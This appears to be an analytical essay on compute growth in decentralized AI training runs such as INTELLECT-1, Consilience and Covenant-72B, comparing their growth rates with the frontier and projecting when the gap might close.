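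Consilience's full plan would have required 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as Covenant-72B used. No decentralized network of the time was likely to manage that. At Covenant-72B's average speed, about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, it would have taken more than two years. Recording Consilience at its announced size would have implied an 80-fold increase over INTELLECT-1 in less than a year, when the true increase was between fivefold and tenfold.

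Pluralis-8B also stopped partway through its learning-rate schedule, after 60,000 of 154,900 steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually until the end of a run. At 8.4 million tokens per step, the full schedule would have covered 1.3 trillion tokens. The text collection used for the run was the same size, so the developers probably planned one complete pass through it. The full run would have taken about 8 × 10²² FLOP, a third more than INTELLECT-1.

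Stopping early also affects quality. When training of Pluralis-8B ended, the learning rate was still about 63 percent of its peak. Models usually improve noticeably as the learning rate approaches zero, so the same compute would probably have produced a better model if the schedule had been planned for the shorter run.

### Why parameter counts mislead

Covenant-72B has 7.2 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, but its developers trained it on only 1.1 times as many tokens, so the number of training tokens per parameter fell from 100 to 15. To keep the ratio at 100, Covenant AI would have needed 7.2 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

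That is almost exactly what twentyfold yearly growth from INTELLECT-1 would have produced by March 2026. Model size therefore grew about as fast as the old trend required, and the entire shortfall was in the amount of training text.

The most misleading case is a model with 107 billion parameters. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a training method that combines pipeline stages, infrequent synchronization and compressed updates. The test ran on 160 of Nvidia's A800 chips, with software limiting the connections between them to 1 gigabit per second to imitate the internet. Training was 357 times as fast as with a conventional method over the same slow connections.

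In March 2026, the blockchain company 0G Labs, whose researchers had worked on this experiment with China Mobile, disputed Covenant-72B's record. In a press release, it called the experiment's 107-billion-parameter model the largest decentralized AI model on record, 48 percent larger than Covenant-72B (0G Labs, 2026).

The experiment was far too short to support that claim. It lasted 4,000 steps, and the paper does not give the number of tokens. Even at a generous 4 million tokens per step, it would have used 16 billion tokens and about 1 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of INTELLECT-1's compute. The true figure is probably much lower, because the training text was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with only about 100 million words. At the reported speed of 3,728 tokens per second, training on as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on would have taken more than nine years.

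The model also looks barely trained, judging by its results. Its loss was 4.20, which is equivalent to choosing each token from about 67 equally likely options. Pluralis-8B reached 2.41, equivalent to about 11 options. The two models used different text, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is very large. A conventionally trained model reached 3.90 in the same number of steps as Qi and colleagues' model, a gap they describe as negligible.

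Soon after the paper appeared, Clark wrote in *Import AI 418* that Qi and colleagues had not, strictly speaking, trained a full model of that size, but had made it much less risky for someone else to try. This is a fair reading. The experiment is useful evidence about bandwidth, but it belongs in a different category from the runs in the table, especially since the chips did not belong to independent owners.

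0G Labs also announced that it had begun to retrain the model publicly and would release its parameters, checkpoints and test results. If the new run completed a trillion tokens on a network of independently owned computers, it would use about 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP and be a real record.

### Jack Clark's forecast for December 2025

Forecasts of parameter counts have the same weakness. In April 2025, Clark predicted in *Import AI 409* that there would be a distributed run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December. Epoch AI described Covenant-72B, which falls within that range, as in progress on December 29, 2025, and Covenant AI published the finished model in March 2026. The forecast was correct if a run counts once it has started, and about three months too early if it has to finish.

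Clark's own practice supports the lenient reading. In the same issue, he counted INTELLECT-2 as confirming his earlier prediction of a 30-billion-parameter run by April 2025, even though Prime Intellect had only just begun the run, with 18 contributors at the time, and had started from an existing model.

Either way, the forecast is weak evidence for twentyfold growth in compute. Going from 10 billion parameters to between 70 and 100 billion would increase compute 50- to 100-fold if the amount of training text grew in proportion, but the actual increase was eightfold.

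### Growth since INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² FLOP in late 2024, and Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³, or 7.9 times as much, around 16 months later. The yearly growth factor is:

7.9^(12/16) ≈ 4.7

This is slightly below the frontier's rate of 5x a year and far below 20x. At 20x a year, the largest run of March 2026 would have used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times as much as Covenant-72B did.

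Errors in the compute estimates are unlikely to explain the difference. If each estimate could independently be wrong by a factor of 3, the growth rate would be between about 1.5x and 15x a year. That range is probably too wide, since both developers published their parameter and token counts.

Timing matters more, because records arrive in large jumps and the date of a single run can greatly change the result. Growth would have been 12x a year if Covenant AI had finished six months earlier, and 3.1x if it had finished six months later. Two runs can suggest that growth has slowed, but they cannot establish a new rate or show whether growth will keep slowing.

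Consilience is a third data point, but its compute is uncertain. With 40 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, it used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's range for the largest runs of 2025 goes up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Consilience is the only run it names that could plausibly be at the top. A 40-billion-parameter model would need 2.5 trillion tokens to reach that figure. The Psyche Foundation lists two Consilience models of that size, so Epoch AI may have counted training that Lidin and colleagues did not.

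| From | To | Increase | Months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | 7.9x | 16 | 4.7x |
| INTELLECT-1 | Consilience, lower figure | 4.8x | 9 | 8x |
| Consilience, lower figure | Covenant-72B | 1.65x | 7 | 2.4x |
| INTELLECT-1 | Consilience, higher figure | 10x | 9 | 22x |
| Consilience, higher figure | Covenant-72B | 0.8x | 7 | No new record |

With the higher figure, growth continued at the old rate until Consilience in August 2025 and then stopped. With the lower figure, growth had already slowed by then and slowed further afterward. The choice of figure makes less difference over the whole period. Between November 2024 and March 2026, the largest run grew 5.6x a year if Consilience holds the record at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and 4.7x a year if Covenant-72B holds it.

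There is also a case for leaving Consilience out. Lidin and colleagues gave the decentralized models seven standard tests, and Consilience scored below INTELLECT-1 on all of them despite using about five times as much compute. On MMLU, which has four options per question, Consilience scored 24.2 percent, no better than guessing, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent. The abandoned schedule may explain part of the gap, since the run would have ended with a high learning rate. Differences in the training text may also have contributed. Comparing INTELLECT-1 with Covenant-72B gives a better measure of progress toward useful models.

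If no larger run appears in 2026, the estimate will fall further, to 2.8x a year, because the eightfold increase will be spread over the two years since INTELLECT-1. But a calculation that ends between two records understates growth, because it includes the time spent waiting for the next record but not the increase that record brings.

### What slowed the growth

Slow communication does not seem to be the cause. OpenDiLoCo's chips spent 90 to 95 percent of the time computing while training a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and Covenant-72B's spent 94.5 percent with a model 65 times as large. If slow connections had limited the largest runs, that share should have fallen.

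The number of nodes hardly grew, partly because too few owners took part. The world had enough chips, but Covenant-72B required servers with eight of Nvidia's newest chips, and few independent owners have such a server. Pluralis required much less hardware and had to turn most applicants away.

The developers' decisions may matter more than either. Nous moved from one very large model to several small ones. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, centrally. A month after publishing its model, Covenant AI left the network that paid its participants. When only three or four companies attempt record runs, a few such decisions can halt growth for a year.

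This can support two conclusions. The decisions may have had little to do with size, in which case one new, well-funded project could restore fast growth. Or the companies may have changed course because larger decentralized runs offered too little for their cost, which would be an effect of size even though no technical limit forced them to stop. The runs alone cannot show which explanation is correct, and none of the companies has published the costs that might.

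### The present gap to the frontier

Training compute at the frontier is even harder to measure, because there seem to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,050 times Covenant-72B's compute, so the measured gap is still roughly 1,000x.

The actual gap is probably larger. If the frontier kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, the largest run of November 2026 would use about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 9,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Companies have the machines for larger runs, since the capacity of the largest data center rose about fivefold in the year after Epoch AI's analysis. But training runs may not have grown with it, because developers also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Grok 4 may also have been unusually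 large for its time.

If decentralized training gained on the frontier by a factor of 4 each year, starting from a gap of 9,000x instead of 1,000x would delay parity by about a year and a half. If it does not gain at all, it will never reach parity from either starting point.

### Projections from a thousandfold gap

The following projections start from a gap of 1,000x and assume the frontier grows 5x a year. They differ only in how decentralized training grows.

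| Growth of decentralized training | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 20x | 63x | None | Decentralized training far ahead |
| 20x at first, slowing as the gap closes | 100x | 13x | 2.5x |
| Constant 5x | 1,000x | 1,000x | 1,000x |
| 20x up to a fixed ceiling, 5,000x headroom | 63x | 625x | 2 million x |
| 20x up to a fixed ceiling, 50x headroom | 500x | 62,500x | 200 million x |

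If growth rates stay constant, decentralized training would match the frontier's training compute in five years. Decentralized models would probably still be worse at that point, because low-communication methods waste some compute. Epoch AI estimates a sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes, which would delay parity in effective compute by another 1.3 years.

The second row uses the catch-up law. Decentralized training gains on the frontier by a factor of 4 a year when the gap is 1,000x, and the logarithm of this factor falls in proportion to the logarithm of the gap:

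ln(gap after t years) = ln 1,000 × e^(−0.2t)

The constant 0.2 is ln 4 / ln 1,000. Decentralized training would still be growing about 8x a year after five years, and about 6x a year after ten. It would come within a factor of ten of the frontier after five and a half years, and that date may matter more for policy than the exact date of parity.

The recent slowdown fits this law badly because it came while decentralized training was still about 1,000x behind the frontier. The law can explain it only if decentralized training is converging to a level far below the frontier, as in conditional convergence among countries. In that case, a network growing at the same rate as the frontier has already reached its long-run position relative to it, and the 1,000x gap would be roughly permanent unless independent owners gained a larger share of the world's chips.

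In the third row, the recent rate continues. With the slightly lower estimate of 4.7x, the gap would widen to about 1,800x over ten years, a negligible change given the uncertainty.

If decentralized training instead has a fixed ceiling, 5,000x headroom would let it get within about 19x of the frontier after 2.8 years. It would then stop growing, and the gap would widen 5x every year. With 50x headroom, it would never get closer than about 160x. In the table, growth stays at 20x a year until it hits the ceiling. If growth slowed gradually before then, decentralized training would not get as close to the frontier.

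The frontier is unlikely to grow 5x a year for ten years, so the ten-year column should not be taken literally. At that rate, the frontier would reach 5 × 10³³ FLOP, nearly ten million times Grok 4's compute. If the frontier slowed to 2.5x a year and decentralized training continued at 5x, the gap would halve every year and close in about ten years. Decentralized training could therefore catch up without returning to its old pace, unless whatever slowed the frontier also slowed decentralized training.

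### How long Epoch AI's headroom would last

Epoch AI concluded that today's networks could grow large enough to train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. The lower figure is based on Folding@home and the higher one on Bitcoin, with a small allowance for longer runs. A run at Folding@home's peak speed would use 42 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and one on hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's would use about 6,300 times as much. This range is similar to Epoch AI's, so Covenant-72B has used up almost none of the estimated room for growth.

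Epoch AI took this to mean that the current fast growth could last 3 to 6 years. At 20x a year, the headroom would run out much sooner:

log 50 / log 20 ≈ 1.3 years

log 5,000 / log 20 ≈ 2.8 years

The longer period is possible if the ceiling rises while the networks grow. Let H be the headroom at the start and c the factor by which the ceiling rises each year. Growth at 20x meets the ceiling after T years, where:

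20^T = H × c^T, so T = log H / log(20 / c)

| Yearly rise in the ceiling | Time with 50x headroom | Time with 5,000x headroom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.5x | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 2.5x | 1.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 5x | 2.8 years | 6.1 years |

Only the last row matches Epoch AI's range. Dividing by log 4 instead of log 20 gives the same answer, so Epoch AI may have used the rate at which decentralized training gains on the frontier instead of the rate at which it grows. This is a guess, because Epoch AI does not show the calculation. Average growth of about 4x a year would also make the headroom last 3 to 6 years, but that is slower than the current growth the article describes.

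Better chips alone would not explain a ceiling that rises 5x a year, because they would raise it only about 1.5x a year if owners' budgets stayed the same. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5x a year. The ceiling could rise faster than that for long only if independent owners lent a growing share of the world's chips. They could do this for a few years because they lend almost none now, but frontier companies are trying to buy the same chips.

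If the ceiling rises 2.5x a year, decentralized training could grow 20x a year for between two and four years. Its growth would then slow to 2.5x a year, and it would start falling behind the frontier again unless the limited supply of chips had slowed the frontier too. In the least favorable case, with 50x headroom, it would stop catching up while the gap was still about 74x.

None of these limits explains the recent slowdown, because the largest run would have to be dozens of times bigger to reach even the lowest of them. If growth stayed at 4.7x a year and the limits did not rise, the largest run would reach them in 2.5 to 5.5 years. This is close to Epoch AI's range, but for a different reason.

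### Observations that would separate the cases

The next few record runs will quickly distinguish some of these paths but will barely help distinguish others. Suppose the largest run by the end of 2026 uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows how large the record would be at the end of each following year.

| Growth of decentralized training | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 20x | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
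| 20x at first, slowing as the gap closes | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| Constant 5x | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 20x up to a fixed ceiling, 50x headroom | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

By the end of 2028, constant 20x growth would produce a run 16 times as large as constant 5x growth, a difference too big to be explained by errors in the estimates. Constant 20x growth and catch-up growth would differ by a factor of less than 2 in 2028 and less than 3 in 2029, which is within the usual error for even a well-documented run. A low fixed ceiling would be equally hard to distinguish from constant 5x growth, since the two paths cross between 2028 and 2029.

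The inputs would provide earlier evidence. If the next record comes mostly from newer chips and a longer schedule, as Covenant-72B's increase did, the supply of nodes is still the likely obstacle. If it comes from using hundreds of nodes, something else has become the main obstacle. Application data would help explain why a network is small. A long waiting list, like the one at Pluralis, indicates that the software or the operator is limiting the run, while unfilled places indicate that too few owners have suitable machines or that the reward is too low. The share of planned tokens that developers complete also matters, because they can announce a very large model long before they have the machines to finish training it.

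A change in frontier growth would test the catch-up law directly. If frontier growth slowed and decentralized developers kept their pace, the gap would narrow, and decentralized growth should then start to decline even if developers still had plenty of machines. If decentralized growth fell only when machine owners stopped joining, a ceiling would be the better explanation. The test requires compute estimates for new frontier models, but developers and outside analysts have stopped producing them for the largest ones.

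One more large run would not prove that fast growth had returned. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $16 million at March 2026 H100 rental prices and the efficiency of a good data center, so a single investor could fund it. The next twentyfold increase in compute would raise the cost to about $330 million, and the one after that to $6.6 billion. Cheaper chips might cut the last figure to $3 billion by 2029, but that is still far more than any decentralized project has raised for a training run.
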